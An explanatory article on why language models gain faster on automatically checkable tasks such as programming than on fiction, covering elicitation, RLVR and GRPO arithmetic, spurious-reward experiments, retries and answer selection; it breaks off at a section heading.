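# Why AI models do better at programming than at creative writing, and what this means for prompting

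## What makes a task checkable, and what it means to elicit an ability

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, including code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models have improved unevenly. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in popular Python software, scores rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year, according to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Progress in fiction has been less even, and it is harder to measure because readers judge stories by taste and good readers disagree.

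A common explanation is that a computer can check whether a program works but not whether a story is good. An automatic check lets developers draw out a model's ability in advance, during training and product design. Without one, more of that work may fall to the user, who has to find the right words for the request. To test this explanation, we need to know what makes a task checkable and what it means to draw out an ability a model already has.

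### From training to product

Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but does not reliably answer requests. They then refine it in post-training, where they may show it examples of good answers, reward outputs that people prefer, or reward outputs that pass an automatic check. The last method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, reports that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from making models larger.

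A prompt is the text a user gives to the finished model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a product's developer places before the user's message. A harness is the software around the model that supplies it with instructions, tools, files, test runs and retries. Anthropic uses "scaffold" to mean the same thing, though some engineers distinguish the two. Coding products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each combine a harness with a model. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* says that two products with the same model "can feel completely different".

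### What a model can do and what it does

A model's ordinary work can fall well short of its best. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes capabilities, which are skills, from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways. It concedes that the boundary is hard to draw precisely.

In *Learned but Not Expressed*, Shigemura (2026) gave three leading models ten scenarios, each both as a request for a short story and as a request for practical advice, and ran the whole set five times. None of the 300 answers, half of them stories, solved its problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else without a cause. When Shigemura asked the same models directly for examples of such solutions, they supplied them in 75 of 90 trials. One limit of the experiment is that Shigemura classified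 all the answers alone. Still, it suggests that these models keep to ordinary cause and effect by default when given a plain request. It didn't test whether they could write a good story around a miraculous rescue, which is much harder than listing examples.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies it because a test that misses some of a model's abilities will understate its risks. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, and generating several answers and choosing the best. It cites research estimating that such techniques help about as much as using five to twenty times more computation in training.

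The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a user gets and the best that the same model could be brought to give. The gain from prompting is narrower, since it covers only what a change of wording achieves on the same model and task. For a user who starts from a plain request:

- elicitation gap = best achievable score − score with the plain request
- gain from prompting = score with a tuned prompt − score with the plain request

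The gain can never exceed the gap, and it may be far smaller. Nobody observes the best achievable score directly, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. METR (2024), a nonprofit evaluator, therefore aims in its guidelines for testing models to measure the capability someone could reach with a plausible amount of further work.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games, show how large the elicitation gap can be. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports that the model scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. People using the standard harness therefore faced a gap of at least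 37 percentage points, which changing the harness closed.

Both definitions require a score, which a puzzle game provides but a short story does not. Two competent judges may prefer different versions of a story, and then the size of the gap depends on the judge. This makes claims about "hidden" writing ability harder to establish than claims about hidden coding ability, even before anyone asks what causes the difference.

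The phrase "prompt tuning" has two meanings. For someone typing into a chat window, it means rewording a prompt and testing whether the results improve. Machine-learning researchers also use it for a training technique in which a developer keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts a short series of numerical vectors placed before the input. These vectors need not correspond to words, and computing them requires access to the model's internals. The gain from prompting refers only to improvement from rewording.

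### Four places where elicitation can happen

Training, repeated attempts while the model is running, the product, and the user's prompt can each elicit the same ability.

Training can greatly improve a model's performance. METR (2024) tested successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that included programming, system administration and question answering. With the same simple harness, the base model succeeded on 5% of the weighted task set, and the version that OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 succeeded on 30%. That improvement was about as large as the one METR got by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, though it may overstate the benefit of post-training because METR had spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for the base model. With training, the line between drawing out an ability and adding a new one is also blurry, and a higher score alone doesn't show which has happened.

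Letting a model attempt a problem repeatedly gives it more chances to solve it without changing the model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit repeated answers to each problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the share of problems solved rose by 17 percentage points between the first submission and the last, to 1.7 times its starting level. A problem counted as solved if any submission was correct, so a user would get the whole gain only if they could identify the correct one.

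The product is the harness together with the system prompt and the settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled when the company turned on two settings, one that retained the model's earlier reasoning and one that condensed long histories. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 62.2% with the best public one. The leading harnesses often contained separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and trying again, which a patient user might otherwise have typed.

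How much the user's prompt can add depends on what the other three have already supplied. After OpenAI's post-training, METR tried to improve GPT-4's performance further with reworked prompts, better tools and a second model that chose among eight possible actions at every step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. METR tentatively inferred that little easy improvement remains once a model has been competently post-trained. The SWE-bench figures fit poorly with a general version of that claim, although the best harnesses there had an advantage because they were built around that one benchmark. METR also ran two publicly available harnesses on the same model, and both did noticeably worse than its own simple one, so careless elicitation can also lower performance.

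### How checkable a task is

Whoever does this work, wherever they do it, has to be able to tell a better result from a worse one. A task is checkable if a program can score its result automatically, reliably and with little compute. (The usual term in research papers is "verifiable".) A task is subjective if people judge its result by taste, so that competent judges can disagree. Many tasks lie somewhere in between, because a task can meet each of the three conditions for being checkable to a greater or lesser degree.

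Checks most often fall short on reliability, even in programming. Anthropic describes how a task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, could require a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests checked for it in only one place. A model could follow every instruction and still fail. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. Medical advice is an intermediate case. McFadyen and colleagues had a language model score it against criteria written by physicians, which is automatic and fairly cheap but leaves room for judgement.

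People can also make a task more checkable. In his July 2025 post *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that checking and solving can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A factual essay can take longer to check than to write, because every statement has to be looked up. Preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem instantly, and with a good set of tests, nobody has to read through a program to find out whether it works.

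Kim's *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests included, from problems that can be checked only with privileged information, such as the known answers to old competition questions. A developer can use those answers to train a model. A user with a new question benefits from that training but has no answer key to check the result against. When a coding task includes tests, both the developer and the user can use them.

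### What Karpathy and Wei predict

Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, a post of November 2025 by one of OpenAI's founding members, asks how far an AI system can "practice" a task. Karpathy gives three conditions:

- **resettable**: the system can start a new attempt;
- **efficient**: it can make a great many attempts;
- **rewardable**: some automated process can reward any particular attempt.

Where all three hold, Karpathy expects rapid progress, possibly beyond the level of top experts, with mathematics and code as the leading examples. He expects slower progress in creative and strategic work, and in tasks that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense. Improvement there has to come from imitating human examples or from skills that carry over from other training, and he considers neither dependable.

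Wei's "verifier's law" makes a bolder claim. It holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

- **objective truth**: everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- **fast**: checking one solution takes seconds;
- **scalable**: many solutions can go through the check at once;
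- **low noise**: the result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely;
- **continuous reward**: the check can rank solutions, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei's reasoning is that a neural network learns most when it can train in many small steps, each giving a lot of information about what worked. Wei expected that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem with all five properties, and predicted a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much more capable on verifiable tasks than on others.

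Neither post reports an experiment. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of those were easy to verify. But Wei also points out that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so there are few hard-to-check tasks to compare with the easy-to-check ones. The record supports the view that AI can solve checkable tasks, but it provides much less evidence about how badly AI does on other tasks. No measurement supports the word "proportional" either. The posts are best read as a hypothesis with a plausible mechanism, and Karpathy has since added other factors.

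### A sorting function and a short story

Suppose a user makes two requests: a function that sorts a list of numbers, and a short story of 500 words.

Correctness for the function can be fully defined in one sentence. The output is right if no number is smaller than the one before it and the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. A program can test both conditions on thousands of lists in moments, without an answer key. Both conditions are necessary, because a function that always returned an empty list would pass the first.

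No such sentence exists for the story, though a program can still check a good deal about it.

| | A program can check | A program cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting function | order of the output; missing or extra numbers; behaviour on empty lists and repeated values; speed; use of memory; formatting rules | whether another programmer would find it easy to read; whether the names are well chosen; whether the design suits the rest of the project |
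| 500-word story | number of words; most spelling; presence of a required name or object; banned phrases; passages copied from a known collection | whether the characters convince; whether the ending satisfies; whether the voice is distinctive; whether the story is worth reading |

Both tasks have checkable and uncheckable parts. The story has a checkable property, its length, and the function has an uncheckable one, its readability. Engineers already work with this division. Anthropic notes that evaluations of coding usually rely on tests to judge correctness and on a language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria, to judge the overall quality of the code.

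The two tasks differ in how much of their value is checkable. A user can learn most of what matters about the sorting function by seeing it pass a thorough set of tests, but confirming that the story is exactly 500 words long reveals almost nothing about whether it is any good.

Fiction meets all of Karpathy's conditions except the reward. It is resettable and efficient, because a model can start a new story as easily as a new function and can write thousands of either in an afternoon. Wei's list shows why the missing reward is hard to supply, since human readers are slow and they disagree. Developers can replace them with a reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences, or with a model that applies a rubric. Both make scoring fast and scalable, but they don't create agreement about what a good story is, and the scores may drift away from what readers value.

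Users can make a writing task slightly more checkable by changing what they ask for. If they request a 500-word story that mentions a lighthouse and contains no dialogue, a program can check three things instead of one. The story could still be bad even if it passes all three checks.

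## How training against automatic checks builds prompting into the model

A prompt works by making some kinds of answer more likely. If a user adds "work step by step" to a maths question, the model writes out its working more often, and answers with working tend to be right more often. RLVR can produce the same shift by changing the model's parameters, so that the model writes out its working whether or not anyone asks. The developer does this training once, and users no longer have to discover the phrase.

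### One round of training

RLVR starts from a collection of tasks with answer keys or tests. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The model makes several attempts at the same task. They differ because the model chooses each word partly at random.
2. The check gives each attempt a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
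4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes methods that compare attempts within a group as a predominant approach to post-training. The best known is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model ought to do on each task. GRPO uses the group's own average instead, which saves computation, as *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) explains. Each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

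advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are then:

- for each pass: (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- for each fail: (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Every word in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Suppose the model wrote out its working only in the two successful attempts. The update then makes written working more likely and bare answers less likely. Over many problems, these updates have the same effect as adding "work step by step" to the prompt, although the training program has no rule that favors written working.

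If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns only from tasks that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that if a base model cannot produce a single correct attempt, reinforcement learning has no signal to improve it with.

The formula also gives rare successes more weight, because it divides by the spread of the scores. With one pass in eight, the successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, while with four passes each gets only +1. GRPO in its original form also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per word than a short one. When Liu and colleagues removed both divisions, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not drop. Researchers had often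 read the growing length of answers during training as a sign that models were learning to reflect. Liu and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, a very large base model, already wrote things like "wait" and "verify" before any reinforcement learning.

With short stories the loop breaks down at the second step, for want of a trustworthy reward.

### What happens to the difference between prompts

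If training does the work of a good prompt, then prompts that give very different results before training should give similar results afterwards. Liu and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-Math, a family of open models that the Chinese company Alibaba trained for mathematics. They varied the template, meaning the fixed text around each question. The "R1 template" describes an assistant who thinks first and then answers, with markers around each part. The "Qwen-Math template" asks the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. A third version contained the question alone. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks, in per cent:

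| What the model received | 1.5-billion-parameter model, before | The same model, after RLVR | 7-billion-parameter model, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | about 40 | 0.0 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | about 40 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | not tested | 23.8 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | about 40 | 38.2 |

Before training, the choice of template changed the smaller model's score by 25 points and the larger model's by 38. After training, the smaller model scored about the same in all three versions. The run with the R1 template gained roughly 32 points, but deleting the template without any training would have gained 25. Liu and colleagues conclude that the unsuitable template had destroyed an ability that training then rebuilt, and they warn against crediting reinforcement learning with the whole improvement.

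With the R1 template, which suited the model badly, the difference closed only when the training questions were varied. With narrow sets, the model's scores levelled off lower. With the Qwen-Math template, the best final result came from about 8,000 grade-school questions, much easier than the test. Questions that easy could hardly have taught the model competition mathematics, so Liu and colleagues infer that training on them reinforced sound reasoning the model already had.

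The experiment also doesn't show that a single trained model would do equally well with any wording. Each run used one template throughout, so training compensated for whichever wording the researchers had chosen. This limit matters little for a product's fixed system prompt, but it matters more for what users type, because their wording varies.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found similar behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. They tried five prompts on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The model scored 49.4% with its default prompt, 55.8% with one that only announced a maths problem, and 61.6% and 63.2% with two prompts from other research projects. The highest score, 68.8%, came from a passage of "Lorem ipsum", which is meaningless placeholder text. Other random prompts did not always help. After RLVR, the model scored similarly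 with three of the prompts, including the default.

In another experiment, Shao and colleagues used both prompting and training to get models to answer with Python code. For the prompting test, they forced every answer to open with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's from 36.2% to 60.4%. For the training test, they used the default prompt and gave a reward of 1 to any answer that contained the word "python", whether or not the answer was correct. Within 20 training steps the larger model was using code in more than 99% of its answers. Both models improved at least as much as they had with the added opening line, so training had built the effect of that line into the models.

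The same opening sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, from 36.8% to 15.2%. Even the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B lost 19.4 points. A user who copies a successful prompt from one model to another can therefore get worse results. Training with an accurate check avoids this problem because it strengthens whatever works for that model. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reasoned badly in code, and training with correct answers made it use code less. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports more generally that the reasoning patterns with the highest success rates become more frequent after RLVR.

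Training can also improve a model more than a good prompt would. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that placing one solved problem in the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 75.4%. Training on one problem with RLVR raised it more. On AIME 2024, a hard 30-question competition exam, Liu and colleagues got at most 16.7% from the same model by changing the prompt template. After 27 hours of training on eight processors, the model scored 43.3%.

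Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the same model before that training when it is given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step, since neither requires further training. If the base model is badly prompted, the comparison will count gains from prompting as gains from training.

Some of what training builds in is only the format of the answer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) compared released models before and after RLVR on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics. Common scoring programs often look for the answer inside a box. Of the outputs with a readable answer, 26.6% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58.3% of the trained models'. Lyu then rescored the outputs with a program that also read answers stated in ordinary text. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported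 improvement disappeared. When the prompt itself asked for a box, 79% of the improvement still disappeared, because the trained models followed the request more reliably. Following the format reliably helps a developer whose software has to read the answer, but it doesn't make the answer any better.

### Rewards that carry no information

The best-known result in *Spurious Rewards* came from replacing the check with something worse. Shao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model with several kinds of reward and measured the change on MATH-500, from the same starting score of 49.4%:

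| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer at all in a box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, and the group comparison should cancel it out, because good and bad attempts are equally likely to score above the average. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to a detail of GRPO called clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of any word. The limit acts unevenly and tends to reinforce what the model was already likely to write. When they switched clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, though scores in some runs still rose or fell by chance.

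This model already tended to write Python. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, even though it couldn't run the code and had to make up the output. It got 60.9% of those answers right, but only 28.0% of the rest. Training with random rewards reinforced the habit, raising the share of answers with code to about 95%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model had switched from plain language to code.

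Uninformative rewards did not help most other models. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly failed to improve or got worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two kinds of task, and attributes such differences to how well a model already suits the task.

This is strong evidence that a model's score can rise after RLVR without the model learning anything about the subject. The check is still necessary, though. When the Qwen model was rewarded for correct answers, its use of code first rose and then fell, while its accuracy when it answered in plain language improved. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign of real learning. The clearest test is AIME 2025, a competition exam written after all the models they used. Training on correct answers had a clear advantage on this exam, while the other rewards changed the score by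 between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The exam has only 30 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little.

Another possible explanation is that the model is remembering answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes surprising Qwen results to contamination, meaning that the benchmark questions had appeared in the model's pretraining data. If so, RLVR on random rewards helps the model recall answers it has already seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a mechanism inside the network by which training switches the model from reasoning to recall. Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argues that spurious rewards can also help where there is no contamination. The gains disappear on AIME 2025, which fits the memory explanation, but Shao and colleagues suggest that the new questions may be further from what the model knew. In their revised abstract of February 2026,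 they concede that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

Both explanations count as elicitation in the broad sense, because the code habit and the remembered answers were in the model before training began. But only the code habit will help a user with a new problem.

### Does a true check add new ability?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR with correct rewards gives a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They argue that if a base model solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts, training did not create the ability to solve it.

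Their results for Qwen2.5-7B on held-out competition problems, in per cent, show both sides of the effect:

| Stage of training | Solved in a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the chance of success in a single attempt. It also slightly reduced the number of problems that the model could solve at all. Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in models trained on coding problems. In one block of problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the starting model solved 23. The trained model failed on four of those and solved one new one, for a total of 20.

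A model with 256 guesses may reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read through the solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school questions that the base model solved, at least one solution was sound. A program is also very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. For only two problems, they also measured the probability that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found it well within the base model's usual range.

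The results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. On MATH-500, the model solved 97.2% of problems within 256 attempts after 150 training steps, compared with 96.2% for the base model. Some of the other training algorithms tested also matched or slightly beat the base model. In most of these comparisons, training makes the model much more reliable with only a small loss of range.

That gain is the one most users care about, since they usually ask once and read one answer. The table also roughly shows the size of the elicitation gap. Before training, the model scored 59 percentage points higher with 256 attempts than with one, and training closed 18 points of that gap. Yue and colleagues found that six algorithms all left more than 40 points between the trained model's single attempt and the base model's 256. Even on checkable tasks, then, developers leave a great deal of ability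 for other methods to bring out.

*ProRL*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, challenges the conclusion that RLVR cannot go beyond the base model. It reports that much longer training uncovers strategies that the base model does not find even with extensive sampling. The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* compares the two results and finds that the outcome depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training. It notes that ProRL expanded the range of problems the model could solve on some difficult coding tasks but reached a plateau on others. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps and performance sometimes began to fall. BroRL, the company's next method, increases the number of attempts at each problem.

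*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers a different reply. When its experiments applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint, the model improved both in a single attempt and over 32 attempts. The paper proposes that RLVR merely sharpens a model when earlier fine-tuning has already shown it solutions to the same questions. However, 32 attempts may be too few to settle the matter, because in Yue and colleagues' work the base model often overtook the trained one only after tens or hundreds. The explanation also doesn't directly fit their maths experiments, which started from base models without a fine-tuning stage. It could still apply if pretraining had included worked solutions, as Liu and colleagues suspect of the Qwen models.

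The most recent experiments mostly favour the sharpening view. In *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a comparison that cost about three dollars, RLVR raised Qwen3-14B's mathematics score by 2.1 points on a single attempt and by about 4.8 points over 4 to 16 attempts, but the base model solved more problems over 64 attempts. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations and concluded that training changes which outputs the models produce but leaves their representations of arithmetic errors mostly unchanged.

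*LUMOS* (2026) found that, on two sets of short coding problems, RLVR had no clear advantage over fine-tuning on example solutions, although it did have one in mathematics. An automatic check therefore does not guarantee that training against it will work better than imitation.

*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities depends on whether the starting model ever produces a complete correct solution and whether it has mastered the individual steps. This would explain why careful experiments disagree. In the paper's synthetic experiments, rewarding correct outcomes improved only those models that could already reach some successful solutions, and mastering the steps was not enough. When the researchers first trained a model to combine steps, it began to produce successful solutions, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains.

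This fits the arithmetic of GRPO. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than one in a hundred groups of eight will contain a success, and the model learns nothing from the rest. With 512 attempts per group, about 40% of groups would contain one. More attempts, longer training or a better starting model can each let the model learn from a problem that previously gave no signal, so what RLVR can teach depends on the developer's budget.

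### How far these findings apply to frontier models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small open models. Liu and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, Shao and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion, and Yue and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA's follow-up to ProRL, used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Many of the experiments also rely on Qwen models, which respond unusually to prompts and to random rewards.

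Model size can change the result. Lyu found that format accounted for most of the reported improvement in four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, but for almost none of it in a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe. The exact template scores, the success of "Lorem ipsum" and the gains from coin tosses are the findings least likely to carry over to other models. People who use a commercial product also don't use the raw base model, where the largest differences between prompts appeared.

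The finding that RLVR narrows a model's range may not apply to frontier models either. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model trained for longer would overtake its base model, and they point out that their models answered in a single turn. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, which gives it experience the base model never had. Their measurements therefore don't establish a limit on what frontier models can learn.

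When all the attempts in a group pass or all fail, the formula gives them zero advantage, so this holds for a model of any size trained this way. The closest evidence from a frontier model is METR's study of GPT-4, in which post-training raised the success rate far more than later work on prompts and tools did. But METR did not separate RLVR from the rest of OpenAI's post-training, so we can't tell from its result how much of the improvement came from automatic checks.

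## How a check helps while the model is running: retries, selection and automatic prompt search

A check is still useful after training. A user who can test a program can ask for ten versions and keep one that passes. A developer with a set of scored examples can have software search for a better prompt. Neither method changes the model's parameters, and both are limited by the quality of the check.

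### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the chance that at least one of k = 10 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89. The user still has to identify the correct answer.

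Two attempts at p = 0.2 show how much depends on the choice. Both succeed with probability 0.04, exactly one succeeds with probability 0.32, and both fail with probability 0.64. The choice matters only when exactly one succeeds:

| How the user chooses | Calculation | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect check | 0.04 + 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Judge that is right 70% of the time when the attempts differ | 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.32 | about 0.26 |
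| At random | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.32 | 0.20 |

Choosing at random between two attempts is no better than making a single attempt. The judge provides only 40% of the gain from a perfect check, because a coin toss would already be right half the time.

The formula applies to a single problem, while a benchmark mixes easy problems with hard ones. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, make up to 250 attempts at each of the 300 real software bugs in SWE-bench Lite. The share of bugs fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best system of the time in one attempt. If every attempt at every bug had had a 15.9% chance of success, ten attempts would have fixed about 82%. The actual rise was much slower, which means retries helped a great deal on some bugs and hardly at all on others.

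Much stronger models still gain from retries. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that with five attempts instead of one, the share of tasks solved on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 4 rises by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1.

All these figures rely on the benchmarks' own tests, which are sometimes wrong. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. In a set of programming competition problems, 35 out of 122 had tests that rejected solutions the dataset listed as correct.

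A user with a new problem may have no tests, but can ask the model to write some. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, recommends a general habit of asking for an answer together with a way to verify it. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) measures how well model-written tests identify correct programs. A small Qwen coding model wrote up to 500 programs for each task in the benchmark BigCodeBench, and about 80% of the tasks had at least one correct program among them. CodeT, an existing selection method, used model-written tests to choose among the programs and picked a correct one for 54.7% of tasks. The best possible selection rule using the same test results would have reached 61.7%, still 18.6 points below the share of tasks with a correct program, because correct and incorrect programs often behaved identically on the tests.

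### Choosing without an automatic check

Brown and colleagues also tested other methods of choosing among answers to maths problems without an answer key. With 100 attempts per problem, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of a sample of competition-style problems. With 10,000 attempts, it did so for 98.44%. The selection method that improved most with the extra attempts chose a correct answer for 40.50% of the problems at first and 41.41% at the end.

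Picking the most common answer fails when the correct one appears only once in a hundred attempts. Choosing with a reward model did little better, although there was sound reasoning for a good judge to recognize. Brown and colleagues read the working behind 105 correct answers to easier, grade-school problems and found that more than 90% of it was sound.

Later work has closed much of this gap on questions with right answers. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 reward models and model judges in a system called Weaver. Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the judges, and gives more weight to the accurate ones. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions. The researchers tested it on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, across four sets of maths,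 science and general-knowledge questions:

| How the answer was chosen | Average accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4 |
| Plain average of ten leading reward models | 69.1 |
| Most common answer | 72.2 |
| Weaver | 87.7 |
| Perfect check | 91.9 |

The plain average barely helped, so most of the gain came from working out which judges to trust. Weaver's method assumes that the judges make their mistakes independently, so it protects poorly against mistakes they share.

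A single model can also choose better if it compares candidates. In *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight possible fixes for each bug in SWE-bench Lite, then judged them from the bug report and the proposed changes alone, without running anything. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the bugs. Scoring each fix separately raised this to 28.3%, and comparing fixes in pairs raised it to 33.3%. Separate scores often fail because the judge gives top marks too freely. In one programming problem, a model gave a perfect score to 12 of 16 candidates, although only four were correct.

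Asking the judge again helps only up to a point. Suppose a judge ranks a particular wrong solution above a particular correct one with probability q. Buvanesh and colleagues split this error into two parts:

q = q(1 − q) + q²

The first part, the variance, comes from the judge contradicting itself, and averaging repeated judgements reduces it. The second part, the squared bias, comes from mistakes the judge makes every time, so averaging doesn't remove it. In the experiments, more judging made the rankings steadier, but some wrong solutions still beat correct ones. Across six combinations of small models and tasks, the best method chose a correct answer 14.3 percentage points less often than a perfect check would have with the same 128 candidates. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, the shortfall was about 9 points with eight candidates. A preliminary experiment suggests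 that judges from other models can reduce the bias.

These studies all used tasks with right answers. The quality of a story is a matter of degree, and *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a formula that fits this case better. If a judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality, choosing the judge's favourite gives a fraction ρ of the gain from using a perfect judge. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of ten stories is on average about 1.54 standard deviations better than a typical one, and a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would pick a story about 0.77 standard deviations better. However, the formula assumes that a true quality exists, and for fiction the correlation depends on whose taste defines that quality.

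Users who are choosing for themselves can settle that question by reading. Cunningham lists whether a joke is funny among the things that are easy to check, and reading three versions of a 500-word story takes a few minutes. Retries can therefore help with subjective tasks too, as long as the user is willing to read the results. Users won't read 250 versions, though, whereas a program can test that many functions unattended.

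### How a program searches for a prompt

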